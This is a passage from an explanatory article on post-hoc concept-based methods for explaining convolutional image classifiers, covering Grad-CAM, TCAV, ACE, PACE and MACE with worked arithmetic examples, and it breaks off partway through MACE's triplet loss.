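# Explaining convolutional image classifiers with learned concept embeddings

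## From feature maps to concepts

A convolutional neural network classifies a picture by passing it through many layers of small learned filters. Such networks sort photographs into classes like "zebra" or "police van" with high accuracy, but a person cannot interpret the numbers they compute by looking at them. Several research groups have therefore tried to translate these numbers into concepts. A concept is a visual pattern, such as an ear, a stripe or a stretch of road, that an explanation treats as one unit. One family of these methods learns a smaller space from the network's numbers, represents a concept as a vector in that space, and uses the space to judge whether the concept occurs in a given picture.

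### One picture inside the network

VGG-16, a convolutional network described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), might receive a photograph of a cat sitting next to a dog. The photograph enters as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds the products to give one output number (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). Each kernel produces one grid of outputs, so a layer with 512 kernels produces 512 grids, stacked as channels. Between some of the layers, VGG-16 has pooling steps, which halve the height and width by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 window. After four pooling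 steps, the grid has 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels.

This block of 14 × 14 × 512 numbers is a feature map. (Dumoulin and Visin use the term for the grid of a single channel.) It has 196 positions, each with a vector of 512 numbers, for a total of 100,352 numbers. Each position corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the photograph, but its numbers depend on a much wider area because each layer combines neighbouring points from the layer below. After one more pooling step, three more layers turn the block into 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train the network.

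### What a heat map leaves out

The usual way to explain such a score is a heat map laid over the photograph. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute theirs from the last convolutional layer in two steps. For a class such as "tiger cat" they take the gradient of the class score y, that is, how much y would change if a number in the feature map grew slightly. Averaging the gradient over all Z positions gives each channel k one weight:

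αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heat at a position is then the weighted sum of its channels, with negative results set to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

This method locates objects fairly well. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the hottest region, VGG-16's top guess failed the ImageNet localisation test on 56.51% of images, compared with 61.12% for an older method that uses pixel gradients directly.

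The sum reduces 512 numbers to one, so the heat map can't show which channels contributed. Suppose there are only two channels, with weights 2 and 1. A position with the values (3, 0) gets a heat of 6, and so does a position with the values (0, 6). If one channel responds to ears and the other to stripes, the map doesn't distinguish between them. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their map finds the cat easily but leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". To address this, they multiply the heat map by a finer map of pixel gradients, which brings out the stripes, the pointed ears and the eyes. The viewer still has to recognise these as stripes and ears, one picture at a time, and the map doesn't show how much the stripes counted relative to the ears.

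Viewers can misjudge what a network relied on when they read a heat map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, some with wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see whether it relied on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers studied heat maps and rated how much the image and the caption mattered. Their ratings gave the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Both kinds of map in the test were pixel-gradient maps, so the result may not apply to Grad-CAM.

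A concept-based explanation names a concept and shows how much it mattered. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives as typical questions whether the "glass" concept mattered and whether it mattered more than "paper". *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) adds that gradient-based maps often cover the whole foreground object, whereas people tend to reason from the presence or absence of smaller parts. A concept is hard to define precisely, so *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) lists desired properties instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own and mean roughly the same to different people. They should resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts. The concept should also be necessary for predicting the class correctly.

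Such an explanation can be built into the classifier or added afterwards. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) gives ProtoPNet, a network designed to produce typical image regions as explanations, as an early example of the built-in kind. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) defines a post-hoc explanation as one that applies to an already trained model and changes neither its architecture nor its training. Building the explanation in can reduce accuracy. A forerunner of Grad-CAM required changing the last layers of VGG-16 and retraining it, and the share of images with a wrong top prediction rose from 30.38% to 33.40%. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, also point out that the parts learned by networks with built-in explanations are not always interpretable. Post-hoc methods avoid the loss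 of accuracy, but someone has to show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the classifier actually computes.

### The arithmetic behind the methods

Five hundred and twelve channels are too many to explain one by one, so several of the methods begin by mixing them into fewer. They use a convolution whose kernel covers a single position, which most papers call a 1 × 1 convolution and some a 1D convolution. For example, if three channels hold the values 2, 0 and 1 at some position, an output channel with the weights 1, 0 and 3 receives 2·1 + 0·0 + 1·3 = 5, and one with the weights 0, 4 and −1 receives −1. The same weights apply everywhere, so a block of 14 × 14 × 3 becomes one of 14 × 14 × 2, and no position mixes with its neighbours. This restriction is a handicap for a classifier. Simonyan and Zisserman compared two networks of equal depth, and the one with three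 1 × 1 layers did worse than the one with 3 × 3 kernels throughout, which they attributed to the missing spatial context. The restriction is still useful for explanation, because a method can trace whatever it finds at a position back to one cell of the feature map.

An autoencoder learns such weights without labels. Its encoder compresses the input into a shorter code, and its decoder estimates the input from that code. The reconstruction loss measures the error, commonly as the sum of squared differences between the input and the estimate. Suppose the encoder replaces the vector (4, 2) with its average, 3, and the decoder writes that number twice. The result is (3, 3), with a loss of (4 − 3)² + (2 − 3)² = 2. A second decoder, which outputs 4/3 and 2/3 of the code, rebuilds (4, 2) perfectly. But the vector (2, 4) has the same code, so this decoder turns it into (4, 2) as well, with a loss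 of 8. Training therefore favours the second decoder if only (4, 2) occurs in the training data, but the first if both vectors occur, because its total loss is then 4 rather than 8.

The information the autoencoder keeps for explanations depends on its training images, so an autoencoder trained on zebras may keep different information from one trained on all classes. The loss measures only numerical error, so a channel with large values that doesn't affect the class score can contribute more to the loss than a channel with small values that determines the prediction.

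Where an encoder has also shrunk the height and width of the grid, the decoder has to enlarge it again, usually with a transposed convolution. This multiplies the whole kernel by each input number, places the resulting copies on the output grid, and adds them wherever they overlap. *Transposed Convolution*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which the input and the kernel both have the rows (0, 1) and (2, 3). The output is a 3 × 3 grid with the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 4, 6) and (4, 12, 9). The 4 in the centre is the sum of four overlapping products, 0·3 + 1·2 + 2·1 + 3·0. If the copies of the kernel lie two steps apart instead of one, they no longer overlap and the output grows to 4 × 4. With the same kernel and spacing, a 7 × 7 grid becomes 14 × 14.

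Dumoulin and Visin stress that transposed convolution restores the earlier grid's shape but not its values. In the textbook's example, a convolution with the kernel rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns a 3 × 3 grid of the numbers 0 to 8 into a 2 × 2 grid that starts with 27. The transposed convolution with the same kernel returns a 3 × 3 grid, but its top left number is 27 instead of the original 0. A decoder therefore has to learn its own kernels from the reconstruction loss.

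The last piece of arithmetic measures how similar two vectors are. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them. Cosine similarity compares only their directions. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The nearest neighbour can depend on which measure is used. The vector (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4), so their cosine similarity is 1, but they are 5 apart. The vector (4, 3) has a lower cosine similarity to (3, 4), 24/25 = 0.96, but is only about 1.4 away. In a feature map, (6, 8) would be the same mixture of channels as (3, 4) at twice the strength, so the choice of measure affects whether a faint stripe and a bold one count as the same concept.

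### TCAV and ACE

Kim and colleagues, whose heat-map test appears above, proposed an alternative in the same paper. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at a machine learning conference in 2018. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. In one case, 30 concept pictures from a search engine were enough. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations, which are the numbers at one chosen layer. The concept's direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing from the random pictures towards the striped ones.

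The sensitivity of a class score to the concept is the product of the score's gradient h with that direction v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations of picture x. With a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebras, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of S counts, so the TCAV score is easy to read, but a barely positive sensitivity has the same weight as a large one. Random pictures also yield a direction, though it is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

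In the caption experiment the scores closely followed what each network had relied on, but the method has other weaknesses. Kim and colleagues flatten the layer into one long vector, which gives every position its own weights, so the direction describes a whole picture rather than a region of it. Correlated concepts can also make the scores misleading. Gupta and Narayanan report an objection by Goyal and colleagues, who used pictures in which vertical bars were red and horizontal ones green. Colour can receive a high TCAV score there even when the model has learned to recognise orientation. The method also tests only the concepts that people think of testing.

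In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues set out to remove that last limit with ACE, which searches for the concepts itself, one class at a time. It takes 50 pictures of a class and cuts each into 15, then 50, then 80 segments to catch textures, parts and whole objects, which gives up to 7,250 segments in total. ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network, and groups the resulting activations into 25 clusters by Euclidean distance. It keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and drops clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept and receives a TCAV score. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) notes that the cluster centres can serve as concept vectors.

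People found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants were asked to pick the odd one out of six images, and they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what to call the concepts. On average, 56% of participants described a concept with its most common word or a synonym.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the concepts matter to the network. When they removed the five highest-scoring concepts from pictures that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of those pictures. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected. ACE can also return what looks like one concept several times, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea, and they could not tell whether the network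 itself or the clustering separates the three.

### Three choices

TCAV and ACE work on the activations at their full size. Later methods place a learned concept space between the network and the explanation, and they differ in how they build that space.

The methods differ in how they compress the feature maps. PACE, which trains one convolutional autoencoder for each class, and MACE both learn an encoder. Others use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones. Fifty pictures with 196 positions each make a table of 9,800 rows and 512 columns, one column for each channel. With ten concepts, one of the smaller tables holds ten concept vectors of 512 numbers, and the other records how much of each concept every position contains. The result is easy to trace because each position is approximated by a weighted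 sum of the concept vectors. An autoencoder with non-linear layers can capture patterns that no such sum reproduces, but its codes are harder to trace back to the channels.

The methods also differ in whether each class has its own concepts or all classes share them. Class-specific concepts, as in ACE, can capture details that matter only for one class, but a cat's ear and a dog's ear become separate concepts even where the network represents them similarly. Shared concepts make it possible to compare classes, but a single set must then cover classes as different as zebras and police vans.

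Concept presence is the judgement that a concept occurs in a picture. To make it, a method may compare the vector for each image region with the concept vector and require, say, a cosine similarity above 0.9, or it may read off an activation or train a separate detector. When Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on new pictures, they assigned every segment to the nearest concept, even if it resembled none of them. Presence differs from concept relevance, which is the amount by which a concept raises or lowers the class score. For example, asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that it was not important for the prediction.

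## PACE: one convolutional autoencoder for each class

PACE (Posthoc Architecture-agnostic Concept Extractor) explains a trained convolutional classifier with a separate concept space for each class. Kamakshi, Gupta and Krishnan (2021) presented it at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no labelled examples of concepts. It learns from the feature maps which regions of a picture are relevant to a class and represents the concepts it finds there as vectors.

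### Problems with earlier methods

In their survey *Explainable Image Classification* (2023), Kamakshi and Krishnan, two of PACE's three authors, criticize earlier methods, including TCAV. They argue that if TCAV's concept pictures come from a different source than the classifier's training data, the resulting direction may not capture what the classifier learned.

ACE divides pictures with a segmentation algorithm, but the classifier may not divide them the same way. Suppose a network recognises pelicans by the line where a pale beak meets dark water. The algorithm would probably cut along that line, so neither segment would contain the whole pattern. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) adds that ACE's enlarged segments can have distorted proportions, lose their original scale and look unlike natural pictures.

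ConceptSHAP (Yeh et al., 2020) does not use image segments. It inserts a narrower layer between two layers of the classifier and learns one set of concepts for all classes, whereas MACE learns a separate set for each class. Kamakshi and Krishnan object that both methods extract concepts with multilayer non-linear networks, which are themselves black boxes. PACE instead uses what they call interpretable autoencoders.

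Linear layers are easier to trace than non-linear ones because consecutive linear layers can be combined into one. Suppose two channels mix three inputs with the weights (1, 0, 3) and (0, 4, −1), and the next layer doubles the first channel and adds the second. A single layer with the weights (2, 4, 5) gives the same result for every input. For the input (2, 0, 1), both give 9. But if the network sets negative values to zero between the two layers, the second channel changes from −1 to 0 and the result is 10. No single linear layer can then replace the two for every input. Even a linear autoencoder can have tens of thousands of weights, so "interpretable" can at best mean that someone can trace a result back to the channels that produced it.

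Kamakshi and colleagues describe PACE as, to their knowledge, the first method to extract "class-specific discriminative concepts" automatically from a trained classifier. ACE had already searched for concepts one class at a time, and MACE, which Kamakshi and Krishnan co-wrote, had learned concepts for each class, so the claim to be first depends largely on the word "discriminative". Snow may recur in pictures of polar bears, but it is a discriminative concept only if it helps distinguish polar bears from other animals.

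### Compressing the features

Gupta and Narayanan describe PACE's architecture as a chain of learned parts. A 1D convolution compresses the classifier's features. A convolutional encoder then maps them to the concept space, and a decoder with transposed convolutions maps them back. For a class k and a feature map A, the chain is:

B = compress(A)

E = encoderₖ(B)

Â = decoderₖ(E)

Here B is the compressed feature map, E is the embedding map, and Â is the decoder's estimate of the features. PACE finds concepts by comparing the vectors in E with the concept vectors of class k.

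If, for illustration, the 1D convolution reduces VGG-16's 512 channels to 64, the feature map shrinks from 100,352 numbers to 12,544, one eighth of the original. Each of the 64 new channels needs 512 weights, so the layer has 32,768 weights, which it applies at all 196 positions.

Compression also lets the same design work with several classifiers. ResNet-50, another common convolutional network, ends its convolutional part with 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. A compression layer with 131,072 weights could reduce these to 64 channels too. The encoder, decoder and concept vectors could then keep their sizes, since a convolution works on a grid of any height and width. But PACE has to be trained from scratch for each classifier, because channel 7 of one network doesn't correspond to channel 7 of another.

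"Architecture-agnostic" is a narrower term than "model-agnostic". Kamakshi and Krishnan use "model-agnostic" for methods that observe only a classifier's inputs and outputs, and which therefore work even when the classifier is available only through an online interface. PACE needs access to the feature maps inside the network, and its convolutions require them to form a grid. (*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (2024), a different method for networks called vision transformers, has the same acronym.)

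Compression can also discard information that the classifier uses. The feature vector at each position can vary in 512 independent directions, but 64 output channels can capture at most 64 of them. A change along any of the other 448 does not affect B, so the embedding map and the explanation also stay the same. If the class score depends on one of those directions, PACE cannot show it.

### Keeping the link to the picture

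A convolutional encoder with 3 × 3 kernels and 32 output channels needs only 3 · 3 · 64 · 32 = 18,432 weights, and it returns a grid with a vector of 32 numbers for each position. A fully connected layer would need 401,408 weights to turn the 12,544 compressed numbers into a code of 32. Each number in that code would depend on every input, so the code alone wouldn't show where a beak was.

A convolution also uses the same weights at every position. Away from the edges, a beak on the left of the picture gets roughly the same embedding as the same beak on the right, so one concept vector can match both. TCAV's direction doesn't have this property, because it has separate weights for every position.

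Each embedding matches a region of the image only approximately. With a 3 × 3 kernel, an embedding draws on nine positions of the feature map, which correspond to 48 × 48 pixels of the image. The classifier's own layers already make each of those positions depend on a wider area. If the encoder uses a stride of two, the embedding map shrinks to 7 × 7 and each cell represents 32 × 32 pixels, which may be suitable for locating a wing but too coarse for an eye. ACE handles this problem by segmenting each image at three scales, whereas a single embedding map uses one grid for concepts of all sizes.

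The decoder prevents the encoder from discarding too much information. Without it, the encoder could give every region the same vector, and the resulting perfect matches would explain nothing. The decoder can rebuild the features only if the embeddings preserve the differences between regions.

A reconstruction with the same shape as the original feature map can also pass through the classifier's remaining layers. If the score for "pelican" is 9 with the original features and 3 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has lost something the classifier relied on, even if the reconstruction error is small.

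Kamakshi and colleagues say that PACE tightly integrates faithfulness to the classifier. According to Kamakshi and Krishnan, it does this by tying relevance estimation to the training objective, so that the extracted concepts strongly push the prediction towards their class. TCAV, by contrast, measures relevance only after it has fixed a concept's direction. PACE should therefore produce fewer concepts that are frequent but unimportant, like the asphalt under police vans. But because its objective rewards concepts for raising the class score, PACE may miss useful evidence against a class, such as a short beak that lowers the score for "pelican".

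Training also penalizes similarity between the concept vectors of a class, as *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* notes. Without this penalty, several vectors could represent the same pattern, and the user would see one concept several times.

### Explaining the wrong class

For a classifier with K classes, PACE uses K independent autoencoders, each with its own concept vectors. In a summary of her doctoral thesis on *To Prospective PhD candidates*, a web page of the Indian university NITC, Kamakshi describes such concepts as the blueprint of a class from the network's perspective. People might describe a peacock by its green feathers and blue neck, and the network may rely on the same features or on others.

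Separate autoencoders are useful for explaining a classifier's mistakes. Kamakshi and Krishnan give the example of a network that sorts birds into albatrosses, hummingbirds and pelicans and mistakes an albatross for a pelican. They suggest that a good explanation might point to the albatross's beak, which resembles a pelican's in that picture. PACE would give this network three autoencoders that all accept the same feature map, so the user can apply the albatross autoencoder even though the classifier predicted "pelican". The pelican autoencoder can show which regions resemble pelican concepts, and the albatross autoencoder can show which albatross concepts are weak or missing.

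Users can also compute heat maps for a class other than the predicted one. With Grad-CAM, they only need the gradient of that class's score. However, Kamakshi and Krishnan cite findings that gradient-based maps change little when the class changes. If the maps for "albatross" and "pelican" both cover the whole bird, they don't explain the error. PACE learns a separate set of concepts for each class, so its explanations for the two classes can at least differ.

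Training the autoencoders independently also causes problems. An autoencoder trained only on pelicans still produces an embedding for every region of an albatross image, and some of these embeddings may lie close to a pelican concept by accident. The reconstruction error provides a partial check. If the autoencoder reconstructs the albatross's features much less accurately than those of pelicans, the user should trust its embeddings of the albatross less.

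Scores from different autoencoders are also hard to compare. A similarity of 0.92 to a pelican concept and 0.88 to an albatross concept come from two different spaces, so the larger number doesn't mean that the classifier represented the picture as more like a pelican. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score, and a concept can raise several class scores. Suppose the beak adds 2.0 to the score for "pelican" and 1.9 to the score for "albatross". The pelican autoencoder may correctly report the beak as highly relevant, although it contributes only 0.1 to the difference between the two classes. If the background adds 1.5 to "pelican" and nothing to "albatross", it explains much more of why the classifier mistook an albatross for a pelican.

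This second possibility is realistic. Kamakshi and Krishnan mention that a network may learn to recognise pelicans by the water behind them, which works on its training pictures but fails on a pelican standing on land. PACE could reveal this shortcut if one of its pelican concepts were water. A user who saw only the beak and the wings would have no reason to suspect the shortcut.

### Comparing embeddings with concept vectors

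PACE compares each vector in the embedding map with each concept vector to decide whether a concept is present and where. The result depends on the measure and the threshold. For example, suppose the pelican autoencoder has a two-dimensional concept space in which "beak" has the vector (8, 6) and "water" has the vector (0, 5). The table compares four image regions with both concepts.

| Region | Embedding | Cosine, beak | Cosine, water | Distance, beak | Distance, water |
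|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 8) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 2.83 | 6.71 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 8.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (4, 3) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| 4 | (10, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 6.32 | 11.18 |

For region 1 and "beak", the cosine similarity is (6 · 8 + 8 · 6) / (10 · 10) = 0.96, and the Euclidean distance is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83. Both measures assign region 1 to "beak" and region 2 to "water". If region 1 lies in the fifth row and seventh column of a 14 × 14 grid, the explanation can mark the pixels in rows 65 to 80 and columns 97 to 112 of the photograph as the beak.

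The measures give different answers for region 3. Its embedding points in exactly the same direction as "beak", so cosine similarity gives a perfect match. But the embedding is only half as long as the beak vector, which puts it closer by distance to "water", whose vector is also short. The embedding might be short because the beak is blurred or half-hidden, in which case cosine similarity gives the better answer. It might also be a trace too faint to affect the class score, and then the region shouldn't count as either beak or water.

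The choice of measure also affects where the explanation places the beak. Region 3 is the best match in the picture by cosine similarity, but region 1 is the best match by distance.

Some of this disagreement disappears if the vectors have equal lengths. If both concept vectors had a length of 10, the two measures would always give the same best concept for a given region, but they could still give different best regions for a given concept. If the embeddings also had equal lengths, the measures would agree completely. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 · cosine, so a cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 removes the strength of the response from the comparison, which helps with blurred beaks but hides how faint some matches are.

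At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, region 4 contains neither concept, but at 0.75 it contains a beak. The lower threshold also changes region 1, which now contains water as well as a beak. That may be correct, since a beak can have water behind it, or it may be a false alarm. With labelled pictures, one could count the false alarms and missed beaks at each threshold and choose accordingly. PACE finds its concepts without labels, so someone would first have to work out what each concept is and then mark it in a set of pictures.

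A threshold that works in one concept space may also fail in another. Embeddings with no negative entries all point into the same corner of the space, so even unrelated ones have a fairly high cosine similarity. This similarity averages about 0.64 for long vectors whose entries are the absolute values of normally distributed random numbers. If the entries can be negative and average zero, unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity close to 0. A similarity of 0.6 would therefore be a strong match only in the second case. Since PACE trains each autoencoder independently, the typical similarity between unrelated regions can vary from class to class.

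The penalty for similar concept vectors can also affect these judgements. In the example, "beak" and "water" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If a strong penalty moved "beak" to (10, 0), at a right angle to "water", and the embeddings stayed where they were, region 4 would match "beak" perfectly and region 1 would drop from 0.96 to 0.6. In practice the encoder is trained at the same time, so the embeddings would move too. The explanation would still partly reflect the penalty, and the classifier may not separate beaks from water as clearly as the explanation suggests.

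### What people made of the concepts

Kamakshi and colleagues used PACE to explain two convolutional architectures trained on two datasets, Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2) and Imagenet-Birds. AWA2 contains 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, and Imagenet-Birds consists of bird classes from ImageNet. The datasets test class-specific concepts in different ways. A zebra and a whale differ in almost every part, whereas most birds have a beak, wings and feathers, so the shape of the beak or the colour of the neck may distinguish one species from another.

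AWA2 lists attributes such as stripes and hooves for each kind of animal but doesn't mark where they appear in a picture, so the list alone isn't enough to confirm that a concept vector responds to hooves. Kamakshi and colleagues instead ran studies with people to test whether the explanations were interpretable and consistent. Consistency matters because a vector that matches beaks in one picture and clouds in the next does not stand for a single concept. The results suggested that people could interpret over 72% of the concepts.

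This is encouraging for a method that receives no information about which patterns people can recognise. But the figure cannot be compared directly with the 99% from ACE's odd-one-out test, which measures whether images of a concept look alike. People can pass that test without being able to say what the images have in common.

Up to 28% of PACE's concepts remained unclear to people. How much this matters depends on how relevant those concepts are to the prediction. For example, if a class has ten concepts and the three unclear ones account for 70% of the class score, a user who understands the other seven can explain only 30% of the score. To judge an explanation, one would need to weight each concept by its relevance.

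The 72% also doesn't measure faithfulness. Someone who sees five image regions with yellow beaks will probably call the concept "beak", but the classifier may respond only to the colour yellow. The label would then be interpretable but would mislead the user about how the classifier would treat a grey beak. Changing the beak's colour and observing the class score would show whether the classifier responds to the beak or only to its colour. Kamakshi and Krishnan see ranking features by importance in the same order as the classifier does as a key challenge for post-hoc methods in general. People cannot check that order by looking at image regions.

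A comparison with an untrained network would also help to interpret the figure. Kamakshi and Krishnan describe two tests that Adebayo and colleagues proposed for post-hoc explanations. One test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, and the other shuffles the labels of the training pictures and retrains the classifier. A faithful explanation should change in both cases, but most gradient-based methods failed these tests.

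PACE's autoencoders might find patterns that people can recognise even in the features of a network with random weights, because such a network still responds differently to bright and dark regions or to smooth and striped ones. If people judged half of those patterns interpretable, much of the 72% would reflect regularities in the photographs rather than what the classifier had learned from them.

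PACE's training objective takes relevance into account from the start, which gives some reason to expect better. But a method that optimises a measure of relevance on its training pictures should do well on that measure, so an independent test is still necessary. Such tests have proved hard to design. Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, reports that several measures of faithfulness fail a basic check, in which explanations built from random concepts should score worse than real ones.

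*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* raises a related concern that post-hoc methods can make a classifier appear more interpretable than it is by pushing their concepts towards ones that people already know. PACE's penalty only pushes concepts to differ from each other, so this concern doesn't apply directly. The penalty can still have a weaker form of the same effect, because it makes concepts easier for people to tell apart even if the classifier mixes them.

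### The cost of adding classes

Kamakshi and Krishnan acknowledge that PACE does not scale with the number of classes. Each class needs its own autoencoder, so the number of weights grows with the number of classes. If each autoencoder has the compression layer and encoder from the examples above, with 32,768 and 18,432 weights, and a decoder of the same total size, it has 102,400 weights. The network that classifies three kinds of bird then needs about 307,000 weights for its explanations, and a classifier for all 50 animals in AWA2 needs 5.1 million. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the total is 102 million, not far below the roughly 138 million weights of VGG-16 itself.

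If all classes shared the layers that compress and expand the channels, each class would need its own copy of only the 36,864 weights in between, or about 37 million weights for 1,000 classes. But the shared layers would have to preserve the information that matters for every class, and the autoencoders would no longer be fully independent.

The effect on training time depends on which pictures each autoencoder uses. If each one trains only on its own class, every picture passes through one autoencoder per epoch (one round through the training data). For AWA2 that makes 37,322 passes, the same as for a single autoencoder trained on all classes. Each of the 50 autoencoders then has about 750 pictures on average, with fewer for rare classes. If each autoencoder also processes pictures of the other classes, for example to learn what sets its own class apart, the number rises to almost 1.9 million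 passes per epoch.

*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* notes that PACE, MACE and ConceptSHAP require more computation the more epochs they need to learn their concepts. Its own method evaluates each picture only once to identify concepts and once more to score them. A user of PACE could store the feature maps to avoid recomputing them in every epoch. At four bytes per number, the 14 × 14 × 512 maps for all of AWA2 would take up about 15 gigabytes. Training would still have to run any later layers it needs to estimate relevance.

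Because the autoencoders are independent, they can be trained in parallel, and a user needs only those for the classes they want to examine. Finding out why a 1,000-class classifier confuses albatrosses with pelicans, for example, takes just two autoencoders.

That person also has many more concepts to look at. With ten concepts per class, there are 500 concepts for AWA2 and 10,000 for ImageNet. If 28% were unclear, that would be 2,800 of the ImageNet concepts. Many of the others would be near-duplicates, such as a separate "water" concept for each water bird, and PACE has no step that links them. *SCE* (2024), a later method from the same thesis by Kamakshi, shares concepts between related classes and estimates their relevance only after training, which reduces the computation needed for training.

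## MACE: concept maps and embeddings trained to stay apart

MACE (Model Agnostic Concept Extractor) comes from the same research group as PACE and predates it by some months. Kumar and colleagues released the preprint in November 2020 and published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Both methods learn separate concepts for each class and leave the classifier unchanged. PACE compares an embedding with a concept vector to test whether the concept is present, whereas MACE converts the embedding into a relevance score, which estimates how much the concept raises or lowers the probability of the class.

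MACE needs the feature maps inside the network, so it isn't model-agnostic in the strict sense, despite its name. It can attach to any convolutional layer, but Kumar and colleagues place it between the last convolutional layer and the first dense layer, which connects every input to every output. In VGG-16, this is the step from the 14 × 14 × 512 feature map to a vector of 4,096 numbers. MACE's four modules are a map generator, an embedding generator, a relevance estimator and an output generator.

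### Concept maps

The map generator produces one grid for each concept of each class. It computes each grid with a 1 × 1 convolution that has a single output channel, then sets negative values to zero. When the grid is enlarged to the size of the photograph, its bright part shows where the concept is.

Grad-CAM's heat map has the same form, but its weights change from picture to picture. MACE learns one set of weights for "fox, concept 3" and applies it to every picture, so one can ask what concept 3 has in common across foxes. With VGG-16, ten classes and ten concepts per class, the map generator has 100 such sets of 512 weights each.

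MACE puts no limit on the size of a concept, so a map can cover an ear, a whole body or the background. The map generator learns only through the losses of the other three modules, and none of these losses measures whether a map looks meaningful to a person.

### Concept embeddings

A concept map depends on where the animal stands, so a lion on the left of one picture and a lion on the right of another produce maps that are bright in different places. The embedding generator turns each map into a vector of 32 numbers that should stay the same wherever the concept appears. Each class has its own generator, a dense network with several layers, and all concepts of the class share its weights.

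MACE's dense network has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn from about 400 pictures per animal that an ear on the left and an ear on the right are the same concept. PACE's convolutional encoder doesn't have to learn this because it uses the same weights at every position.

A concept map has only one number for each position, so it no longer shows which channels made that position bright. If the embedding generator processes maps one at a time, it can distinguish an ear from a paw only by the shape, place and strength of the bright region. If it processes all ten maps together, it can also use their order, and could then give concept 3 the same embedding for every picture. Kumar and colleagues write that a stack of maps enters the network and that the concepts share its weights, which fits either possibility.

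### The triplet loss

To train the embeddings, MACE uses the triplet loss, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used for recognising faces. Each triplet consists of an anchor a, a positive p that should lie close to it and a negative n that should lie further away. In FaceNet, the anchor and the positive are photographs of the same person, and the negative shows someone else. In MACE, the anchor might be the "ear" embedding of one fox picture, the positive the "ear" embedding of another fox picture, and the negative an embedding of a different fox concept, such as "legs". The loss for one triplet is:

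L(a, p, n) = max(0, |a − p|² − |a − n|² + α)

The margin α sets how much further away the negative has to be. Once the difference between the squared distances reaches α, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training.

MACE rescales the embeddings to length 1 before it computes this loss. The squared distance is then 2 − 2 · cosine, so the loss becomes:

L(a, p, n) = max(0, 2 cos(a, n) − 2 cos(a, p) + α)

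Kumar and colleagues set α to 1 to make the embeddings of different concepts orthogonal, but when the anchor and the positive coincide, this margin only requires the negative to be at least 60 degrees away. The loss is zero once cos(a, p) exceeds cos(a, n) by 0.5, so if cos(a, p) is 1, cos(a, n) can be as high as 0.5. In the same case, a right angle would require a margin of 2, and FaceNet's margin of 0.2 would be satisfied at about 26 degrees.

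The required angle is larger when the positives lie further apart. Suppose the anchor is (1, 0), the positive (0.8, 0.6) and the negative (0.6, 0.8). The squared distances are 0.4 and 0.8, so the loss is 0.4 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.6. To bring the loss to zero without moving the positive, training would have to reduce the cosine between anchor and negative from 0.6 to 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. As training pulls the positives together, the required angle falls towards 60 degrees.

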